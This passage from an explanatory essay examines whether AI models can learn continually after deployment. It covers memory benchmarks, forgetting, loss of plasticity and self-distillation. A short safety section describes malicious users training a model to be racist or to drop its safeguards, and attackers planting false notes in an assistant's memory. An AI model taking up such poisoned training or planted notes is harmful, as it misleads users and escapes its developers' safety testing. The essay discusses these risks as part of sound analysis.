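Patel argues that human learning compresses experience and that this helps people generalise. In these experiments, compression alone did not help. The Cartridge that had memorised the book's words was very small but still generalised badly. The stored material became useful only with practice at answering questions.

Whoever runs the training decides which documents go into a Cartridge, and the practice questions influence which details it keeps. A Cartridge is a block of numbers, so nobody can read it or delete a line, as they could with a playbook. But it leaves the model's other abilities almost intact. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored the same kind of material in a low-rank adapter, accuracy on unrelated exam questions fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent as the adapter grew. With larger Cartridges, it fell only to 54.3 per cent.

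Training a Cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, which is far too slow to absorb a correction mid-conversation. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest training them at night on idle chips. An assistant could then start each morning with a Cartridge of the previous day's work, which would be a kind of lasting learning without any change to the weights. The researchers found that a model could use two separately trained Cartridges together to answer questions that needed both, but a company that trained one every working night would have 125 after six months.

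## Do current models get better with practice?

Tests of memory and ability usually don't measure whether a model's work improves with experience. Memory tests usually check whether a model can recall something from an earlier conversation, which it could do without getting better at any task, and ability tests mostly consist of unrelated problems. In 2026, several groups built tests that try to measure improvement by having a model work through a series of related tasks or play the same game many times. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so any improvement has to come through the context window or stored notes. According to premise 3, these can't supply the learning that general intelligence requires.

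### Experience against a fresh start

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. They had disguised the column names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. A model could run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer earned 1 − 1/15, or 0.93 points, after one query and 0.80 after three. A model that already knew which table held the electronics reviews could answer another question about them with a single query. Halfway through, the researchers changed the database, so some of what the model had learned was wrong.

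In each of the benchmark's six domains, the problems share a hidden structure that general training should not reveal, so a model has to discover it by working on them. Two or three experts checked that each kind of work was realistic and that memory should help with it. Models may already know the structure of the software domain, because its bugs come from two public Python projects that they could have seen in training.

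A rising score would not prove that a model had learned, since the later problems might be easier. A high score would not prove it either, because a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system in two ways. In the stateful run, it keeps its experience from one problem to the next. In the stateless run, it starts every problem afresh. They then calculate:

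gain = (stateful average − stateless average) / (maximum − stateless average)

Suppose a system averages 0.40 when stateless and 0.55 when stateful, and the maximum is 1.0. Its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent, so experience produced a quarter of the improvement that was still possible. A system that averages 0.80 in both runs performs better but has a gain of zero.

The highest average gain was 25.4 per cent, almost the same as in this example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved it with the whole history left in its context. Applying the formula to each domain's published totals shows where this gain came from.

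| Domain | Task | Hidden structure | Problems | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Forecast furniture demand in three cities from one shop's past year | Growth rates and price effects that stay the same | 12 | 71% |
| Databases | Answer questions with few queries | Layout, units and odd conventions | 40 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | Report which parts of a radio band are in use | Transmitters that fall silent and return | 90 | 24% |
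| Software | Fix bugs in few steps | Where the relevant code and tests are | 19 | 23% |
| Epidemiology | Estimate survival for 36 patient groups from biased studies | Causes of survival common to all the studies | 20 | 7% |
| Poker | Win chips from opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's habits | 120 | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half the total, and without it the average would be about 16 per cent. It may contribute so much partly because the sales task lets a system keep its files, so it can save data that the shop discards every year and use that data to build a better forecasting program.

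A gain of 100 per cent is an unrealistic target. In the database domain, a model would have to answer every question correctly without making any queries, even on the first day. According to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the public leaderboard for the test, work on a human baseline is still under way for some tasks, so nobody yet knows whether 25 per cent is poor by human standards.

### Plain context and memory systems

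Asawa and colleagues also tested systems that choose what to remember. In the notepad version, the model keeps notes, and the software shows them to it at the next step. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE is the playbook method from the previous section. Claude Code compacts its context when it gets too long.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
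| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.2 |

They conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE and the notepad. But Mem0 gained as much as full context with the same model, though its scores were lower. The gains also depended heavily on the model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gained little from having everything in its context.

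ACE did much worse here than in its inventors' tests, where a playbook worked better than a context full of solved tasks. It did get the highest score of any system on the software bugs, 11.6 points out of 19, but it would have scored 10.0 without any memory.

Memory sometimes made performance worse. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

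Two published failures show how this can happen. In the sales task, an agent scored 0.945, judged that its forecast for king-size beds in New York had been too high, and predicted flat sales for the next five years. When that forecast scored 0.936, the agent judged it too low and predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year. Neither score was much reason to change the forecast, and the agent had years of earlier data to consult.

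In the epidemiology task, an agent found that the data for its 15th study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. It had seen those variables in earlier studies and had relevant information in its notes, but it didn't recognize that the notes applied. It decided that the groups belonged to some other study and gave the same three survival figures for all 28. Patel's editors had to avoid both kinds of mistake. They had to notice when something from March was useful in June, without rethinking the whole podcast after one bad episode.

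As of late November 2026, the leaderboard listed only the paper's original 12 systems, so it doesn't show how newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do. Its averages differ slightly from the paper's, which changes some comparisons. Full context and Claude Code tie at 24.1 per cent, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 now gains more than full context (22.4 per cent against 18.9).

### Taking in the new and keeping the old

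A system that learns quickly may also forget quickly. Researchers call the ability to take in new information "plasticity" and the ability to keep using old information "stability". In the poker task, for example, the opponent changes four times, so a player needs plasticity to adapt quickly to a new opponent and stability to recognise an earlier one who returns.

Asawa and colleagues measure stability by a system's gain on the first problem after conditions change, before it has had any feedback on the new ones. They measure plasticity by the gain on all later problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, showed almost no stability, so most of their gains under one set of conditions did not carry over to the next. These figures depend on few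 problems. A run of the database task has only two that count towards stability, and one of them is the first question, when there is nothing to remember.

AgentCL, a test by Shu and colleagues, addresses a related difficulty. If the tasks in a series have little in common, remembering earlier ones doesn't help, so good and bad memory systems perform alike. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL as a set of controlled task sequences in coding, online research and language reasoning. Shu and colleagues designed some sequences so that a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from one task would be useful in a later one, and compared them with ordinary sequences that gave no such guarantee. The controlled sequences showed which memory designs could take in new information much more clearly than the ordinary ones, which barely separated good designs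 from bad. Shu and colleagues also built a memory system that tries to filter out unreliable experiences before storing them, which might have helped the agent that forecast bed sales.

### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests learning with the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, in which a player explores a wilderness and tries to complete objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. Before starting, the player builds a deck of cards that serves as health, time and resources. Harm, called fatigue, removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when none are left.

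Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the first five days of a board game 30 times without improving. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. An experienced human completed 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models stayed far below that. Newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level.

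The models did not learn to limit fatigue as well as an expert, who loses only about 0.6 cards per round to it and can play some 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round and played fewer than eight rounds a day. A player making random moves loses 3.5 and plays about five. The models also rarely tried new decks, although the best deck may score twice as much as the worst and practice games carried no penalty.

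Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player. With it, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor note-taking can't have been the whole problem. A later, more detailed guide had a larger effect.

The human comparison in that report relied on one player's memory of a recent game. Over the following weeks, Epoch AI paid 15 people to learn the game under conditions close to the models', and 13 finished. Each could play up to ten times, and the last two playthroughs counted. The highest human score to date is 21 out of 21.

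Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now uses two different scores. The topline score is the better result from a model's last two games. The learning score compares two sets of runs:

learning score = topline score with ten games − topline score with only two games

A model that completes 14 objectives under both conditions has a topline score of 14 and a learning score of zero. One that goes from 5 to 10 has a lower topline score, but it learned more. The two-game runs already include one game of practice, so the formula doesn't count anything a model learns from its first game. People can't forget the game and start again, so for human players Epoch AI compares the final two games with the first two.

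In September, GPT-6 Astra's topline score was far higher than those of earlier models. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page about one of the benchmark's researchers, Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player had also used the card, and earlier models had played it without discovering its full value. Epoch AI banned it on 22 September, and the scores of several other leading models did not change significantly when they were retested. Epoch AI says that since Astra's release, frontier models have performed better than the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best.

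Astra's jump is not by itself evidence that it learned from practice. A good player could see how strong the card is by reading it, and Astra could get the same perfect topline score whether it worked this out before its first game or during its eighth.

The learning scores are better evidence. In July they were around zero or below. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch AI has seen more capable models write better notes and learn more from them. So July's main result, that models don't get better at this game with practice, was out of date within about three months. But the gain of five objectives is the best result from one setting, and Epoch AI now uses only five runs per setting.

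Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the test, had called the game "extremely well constructed" but found that the setup hindered continual learning. Models filled their notes with anecdotes and contradictions that they never sorted out, and the software could compact their context in the middle of a game without warning. The auditors recommended regular sessions for reorganising notes, warnings before compaction and many more practice games.

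Epoch AI mostly declined. It wants to know whether a model will organise its own notes, and it accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. The auditors, who reviewed the benchmark's first version, also wanted a way to isolate the effect of notes. Epoch AI does this only approximately, through a comparison between ten games and two that it had introduced a few days before the review. It also tried 18 games but stopped in September because the extra practice made little difference.

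These results support the audit's claim that the setup matters. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software compacted its context at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the window was nearly full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. These differences equal 2.8 and 2.5 of the 21 objectives, about as much as most frontier models now gain from practice.

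### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning over a much shorter period. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then use what it has discovered on later levels. The games rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, and people can solve all of them. The score takes into account how many actions a player needs. In one maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra was tested in a special setup that let it run code. It wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols moved.

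When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent. The best score was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50 per cent, after ARC Prize's rescoring in April (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

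Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
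| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it, although its weights were the same. It also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000 without it. What a model can keep of its earlier work evidently greatly affects how well it learns within a game. Even Astra's notes, which ARC Prize singles out for their precision, lost much of what the model needed. This supports the reply that models can learn from their context, provided the context preserves enough. It also gives some reason to doubt that written notes will do just as well.

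Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage. By this measure, a model with fixed weights learned the rules of an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person. Some of the games are public, so developers can train models on similar games, and part of the progress since March may reflect skill the models already had before playing.

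OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning there is almost no room for a better score. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a milestone but says it is not calling Astra AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. They are also short. Human testers tried about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, and Astra's notes last only as long as the game it is playing. The results also don't settle the dispute between Byrnes and Alex, because the games combine basic ideas and don't require a player to build one new concept on top of another, as a linear algebra textbook does.

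### A working week at most

The *Continual Learning Exam*, which appeared in October 2026, is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, which involves maintaining an old processor design, the agent lists the missing bug fixes, then tests a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, obtains security approval and finally writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failed. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

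These numbers look like evidence of poor learning, but they could arise without any change in ability at all. Suppose that a system has the same probability p of passing any level it reaches. It will on average pass this share of the levels:

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)/5

If p is 0.76, the result is 47 per cent, and the chance of finishing a ladder is 0.76⁵, or 25 per cent. Both are close to the actual figures. Since the later levels are meant to be harder, a steady pass rate might mean that the system had learned enough to keep up, but there is no way to tell without a stateless run like the one in Asawa and colleagues' test. After a failure, the exam also gave systems feedback and a second attempt, which raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 configurations. This gain mainly measures how well systems correct their work when told where it went wrong.

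In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed research group let models interact with 134 task environments for 12 hours. The average score at time t closely followed this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the curve's ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted S_max is 55 per cent, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. These values give a score of about 30 per cent after one hour, 48 per cent after six and 51 per cent after 12, so most of the improvement came early. The same formula gives GLM 5.1 a score of only 38 per cent after 12 hours but a ceiling of 63 per cent, which is a reason not to trust the ceilings very far. A longer run also gives a model more time to work on its answer, so the curve reflects both learning and effort.

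Models with fixed weights can therefore get better with practice within a run, at least at some kinds of work and when the software preserves enough of their experience. A version of premise 3 that denied this would be false. But the gains are uneven, and extra practice soon seems to add less. Ten games of *Earthborne Rangers* take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. None of these tests covers anything like the six months, or roughly 1,000 hours, in Patel's comparison, during which an editor has to remember what matters, drop what no longer applies and keep improving after the easy lessons are over.

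They also leave open whether changing the weights would help. Asawa and colleagues designed their benchmark to accept any method of learning, including updating the weights during use, and they hope other researchers will submit systems that do this. All 12 systems on the leaderboard in November learned through context or stored notes.

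## Why do developers not let deployed models keep training?

The most direct way to keep Monday's correction until Tuesday would be to train the sales assistant on it overnight. According to premise 4, developers can't do this well enough with present transformers. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) that continuing to train a network as new data arrives is usually ineffective, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. Developers with a lot of new data have mostly discarded the old network and trained another from scratch on all the data, old and new, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

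### How a new lesson damages an old one

Suppose a model has only two weights, multiplies each by the matching part of its input, and adds the results. With weights of (1, 1), it answers 2 for the input (1, 1), which is correct for its first task. Developers then train it on a second task, where the input (1, 0) should give 3 but the model initially answers 1. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training raises that weight to 3. The model now gets the second task right, but with weights of (3, 1), its answer for (1, 1) has gone from 2 to 4.

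Suppose the second task had been to answer 2 for the input (1, −1). The model first answers 1 − 1 = 0. Training raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount until the weights are (2, 0). The new answer is correct, and the answer for (1, 1) is still 2.

In this model, training on an input x adds some multiple c of x to the weights. The answer for an old input therefore changes by:

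c × (x · x_old)

The product in brackets measures how much the two inputs overlap. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. Since c was 2, the old answer rose by 2×1 = 2. For (1, −1) and (1, 1), the product is 1×1 − 1×1 = 0, so the old answer couldn't change.

The model forgot even though it was large enough to fit both examples. Weights of (3, −1) would give the right answers for both (1, 1) and (1, 0), and training on the two examples in turn would produce those weights. But training on the new example alone does not lower the second weight, and in deployment new examples arrive without the old ones.

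Large networks use the same internal features for many tasks, so they can't avoid overlap. Baseten points out that this reuse also lets them generalise, and argues that continual learning therefore gets harder as a model becomes more general. Every update to a general model risks damaging an unrelated ability, while a model that handles only insurance claims has few other abilities to lose. Baseten sells services for running specialised models, so this conclusion suits its business, but the reasoning fits the two-weight example.

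### How much do large models forget?

Measurements of forgetting vary widely. In one earlier study listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), two successive kinds of post-training lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by about 2 per cent. In another, by Luo and colleagues, repeated fine-tuning lowered performance by about 10 per cent, and larger models forgot more. Even a short training run on a small dataset is likely to cause some forgetting, according to *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which also questions the common belief that low-rank adapters make forgetting a minor issue.

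*What are the real problems of continual learning?* is more optimistic. It cites evidence that larger and pretrained models forget less, and that a network often retains information about an old task after its performance drops, so retraining the output layers can recover the ability. It also notes that developers already train language models in stages on very different data, which couldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. This is a good argument that not every update causes severe forgetting. But developers choose the data for those stages and can test the result before release, whereas they have much less control over what users type.

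How much a model loses its old abilities depends heavily on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained some copies on supplied answers with supervised fine-tuning and others on the model's own answers with reinforcement learning. They tried dozens of settings and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had clearly damaged them. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

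Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose that a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.5 in total. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers as often as the model produces them, so it tends towards 0.8 and 0.2. A fine-tuning dataset might contain only the second answer and push its probability towards 1. The KL distance from the old probabilities is then:

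- Reinforcement learning: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69
- Supervised fine-tuning: 1 × ln(1/0.1) = 2.30

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL distance on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in the language models. (Their proof measures the distance in the direction used here, but the opposite direction predicted forgetting slightly better.) The size of the change to the weights was a much worse predictor. For the image network, they also worked out which correct labels would keep the distance smallest, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

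Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models and also attributed it to training on the model's own outputs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. It also reports that KL distance doesn't fully predict forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody knows whether their pattern holds in the largest models.

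### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues tested for it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network was learning less well.

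The network got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant to walk. Even on a floor that never changed, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

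Dead units are part of the explanation. In a common design, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the gradient through the unit is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In a test with scrambled pictures of handwritten digits, up to 25 per cent of the units had died after 800 tasks. The weights also grew larger, which can slow learning, and more units became redundant.

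Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training. It keeps a running average of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

contribution = |output| × Σ |outgoing weights|

A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 scores 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.08. From time to time, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit can't disturb the network's answers, and exempts the unit from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. In one layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates. With this change, the network apparently kept its ability to learn indefinitely. A penalty on large weights also worked well on the ImageNet tasks.

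According to Amii, the Alberta institute, the researchers think human-level AI would require solving this problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether this problem affects language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each rotation, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. The larger models got better at this at first, but eventually every model got worse. The effect was fairly small, and it also appeared in the three models trained on a constant mixture of the languages.

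Larger models lasted longer. If P is the number of weights, the decline began after about this many blocks of 5 billion tokens:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens. At the earlier estimate of 12 million tokens per employee in six months of office work, 750,000 employees would need six months to produce that many. Pretraining also counts towards the total, so a small model with a very long pretraining might already be past this point at release. The figure is only a rough guide, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolated to a model 22 times larger than any they tested. For an assistant that learns one person's job, loss of plasticity looks like a much smaller worry than forgetting.

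Richard Sutton, who worked on the *Nature* paper, thinks forgetting, too, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of his interview. The paper doesn't establish this. Its main tests measured how well a network learned the next task, and in one of them Dohare and colleagues kept training on old material to rule out the effects of forgetting. They also considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive.

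Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's newer design, which gives each weight its own learned step size. A small step size could protect a weight that old tasks depend on. In the two-weight example, however, the input (1, 0) can only change the first weight, so a model that protected this weight couldn't learn the second task. The idea may work better in a large network, which has more weights to choose from.

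### Too little feedback, and too vague

Even a network that never forgot anything would need a training signal to determine what it learns. Pretraining provides the known next token and RLVR provides an automatic check, but a deployed assistant usually has neither. An employee who receives a bad sales summary may correct the assistant, but she may also rewrite the summary herself or close the window, and then the record looks much like that of a good summary.

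Baseten compares a model that summarises documents with one that acts as an employee. The summariser processes thousands of similar documents and gets many chances to learn from feedback. The employee model may receive an instruction once and have to follow it forever, and its developers can't test all its tasks in advance because they can't list them all. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that current methods still rely on people to prepare the training data. A system that learned like a person would have to collect its own data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

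This makes it harder to take advantage of reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting. In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. In simplified form, each attempt has an advantage:

advantage = its reward − the average reward of all attempts

Some training algorithms calculate an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the same request. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and one attempt in four succeeds, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the others have −0.25. A deployed assistant normally makes a single attempt at each request, so the average equals the reward, the advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing, whether it succeeded or failed. Other algorithms compare the reward with a prediction, but they require someone to train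 the predictor.

A reward at the end also doesn't identify the step that mattered. The usual update adjusts the probability of a whole transcript in proportion to:

advantage × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if an agent makes 50 sensible choices and one bad one, and the task fails, the update discourages all 51. This matters less over many attempts, because the sensible choices also appear in successes. With only one transcript from one customer, the update can't distinguish the sensible choices from the bad one.

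### The cost of separate weights

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. When many people use the same weights, the chip can read them once for dozens of requests, a technique called batching. If every user had different weights, the chip would have to read each user's set separately. Storage would also be a problem, because 1,000 separate copies of Llama 3 70B, at 140 GB each, would fill the memory of 1,750 H100 chips.

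Low-rank adapters avoid most of this cost. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W:

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The chip can calculate Wx for the whole batch and then add each user's small correction, B(Ax). If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, W contains about 67 million numbers, while the adapter's two matrices, A and B, together contain 262,144, or 0.4 per cent as many. Transformer compares an adapter's size to that of a short iPhone video, but says adapters can't handle large changes in skill.

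Frequent updates also create more work for a provider, which has to keep track of versions, test them, and be able to go back to an old one if something breaks. It also has to recompute a saved KV cache if an update changes the weights that produced it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats these demands as a practical limit that may ease, since developers can achieve the same performance with smaller and smaller models. The founders of the company Engram are already counting on this. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they describe training a team's knowledge into a model's weights and imagine a future in which everyone has a model that is always learning.

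A provider could instead train one shared model on all its customers' work. This would keep batching efficient and let each copy benefit from what the others had learned, which is why Patel expects so much from online learning. But a model that had learned one company's pricing plans might reveal them to a competitor. Removing a customer's information on request would also be difficult, because it would be spread across billions of shared weights rather than stored in a file the provider could delete. Separate adapters reduce both risks but give up most of the benefit of sharing.

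### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model before release and assume the results will still apply afterwards. If a full round of safety tests takes a week and the model updates every night, the results are seven versions out of date when they arrive. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that with continual learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore."

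Forgetting makes this worse, because a model's safe behaviour also comes from training. A model that learned to refuse dangerous requests could lose that habit while learning a harmless task, such as editing spreadsheets. Transformer expects that enough updates from well-meaning users would make a model forget its initial training, and that malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. An attacker could change everyone's answers if all users shared one model. Separate adapters would keep most of the damage in the attacker's own copy, but that might be all he needs if he wants to remove its safeguards.

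An assistant that keeps notes also changes after testing, and an attacker may be able to plant a false note. But the model's weights stay the same, and a false note is easier to remove than a falsehood trained into them.

### Which obstacles lie in the architecture?

Only obstacles in the layout of the network itself support the argument's conclusion, and most of these lie elsewhere.

| Obstacle | Kind | Reason |
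|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | Mainly training method, partly architecture | The same network forgets much less with different training data, but shared features make interference possible |
| Loss of plasticity | Training method | Continual backpropagation changes the updates and keeps the layout |
| Scarce and vague feedback | Training method | A new network would receive the same transcripts |
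| Separate weights for each user | Economics | The cost depends on hardware and on the size of the update |
| Privacy of pooled learning | Policy | Customers and the law decide what a provider may learn from |
| Outdated tests and malicious teaching | Policy | Any model that learns after release raises these problems |

Of the reasons developers don't let deployed models keep training, forgetting is the most likely to be a fault in the architecture. *Transformer* describes the brain as storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, where they overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly. A standard transformer has no separate part for fast, lasting storage. If new knowledge overlaps so much with old that every useful update does too much damage, developers may have to add such a part.

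Shenfeld and colleagues' results make that harder to believe. When they kept the network the same and changed only the answers it trained on, the amount of forgetting changed greatly. To support the conclusion, a defender of premise 4 would have to show that some harmful forgetting remains under every practical training method, and that a different network layout would remove it. Showing that today's models are hard to update isn't enough, because much of that difficulty would remain with a better network. For example, if an employee told the assistant that the first quarter starts in April, the provider would still have to decide whether the correction applied to her, her company or everyone.

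## Can a transformer's weights be updated in use without a new architecture?

By Monday afternoon, the sales assistant is writing its summaries the way the company wants, because the correction is in its context. To keep this up on Tuesday, a developer could use self-distillation, which here means training the model to give the same answers without the correction. The Cartridges described earlier used self-distillation to train a small cache without changing the weights, but two papers from January 2026 use it to train the weights of ordinary transformers.

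### A model that teaches itself

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using demonstrations, which are good answers written by an expert. The model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives only a request and writes an answer. The teacher receives the request and a demonstration, and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves too.

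In effect, each token earns a reward:

reward = ln [ p(token | request, demonstration) / p(token | request) ]

Suppose the sales assistant has to name the first month of the first quarter. Without the correction, it gives "January" a probability of 0.8 and "April" 0.1. With the correction in context, it gives them 0.05 and 0.9. "January" then scores ln(0.05/0.8) = −2.77 and "April" scores ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A word the correction doesn't affect has the same probability both times, so it scores ln 1 = 0.

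Self-distillation helps with the problem of vague feedback. Unlike GRPO, it can learn from a single attempt, and it mainly changes the words that the new information affects.

Self-distillation should also cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because the model trains on its own answers. In a test of choosing software tools, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights was right 42 per cent of the time without a demonstration and 100 per cent of the time with one. The model given a demonstration, which serves as the teacher, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on three skills in a row, it kept all three with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill once training moved on to the next.

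They also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach the model about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. They asked it both direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
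| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in context | 91% | 100% |

Lampinen and colleagues found that models use facts less flexibly after fine-tuning on them than when the facts are in context. Here, self-distillation nearly eliminated that difference.

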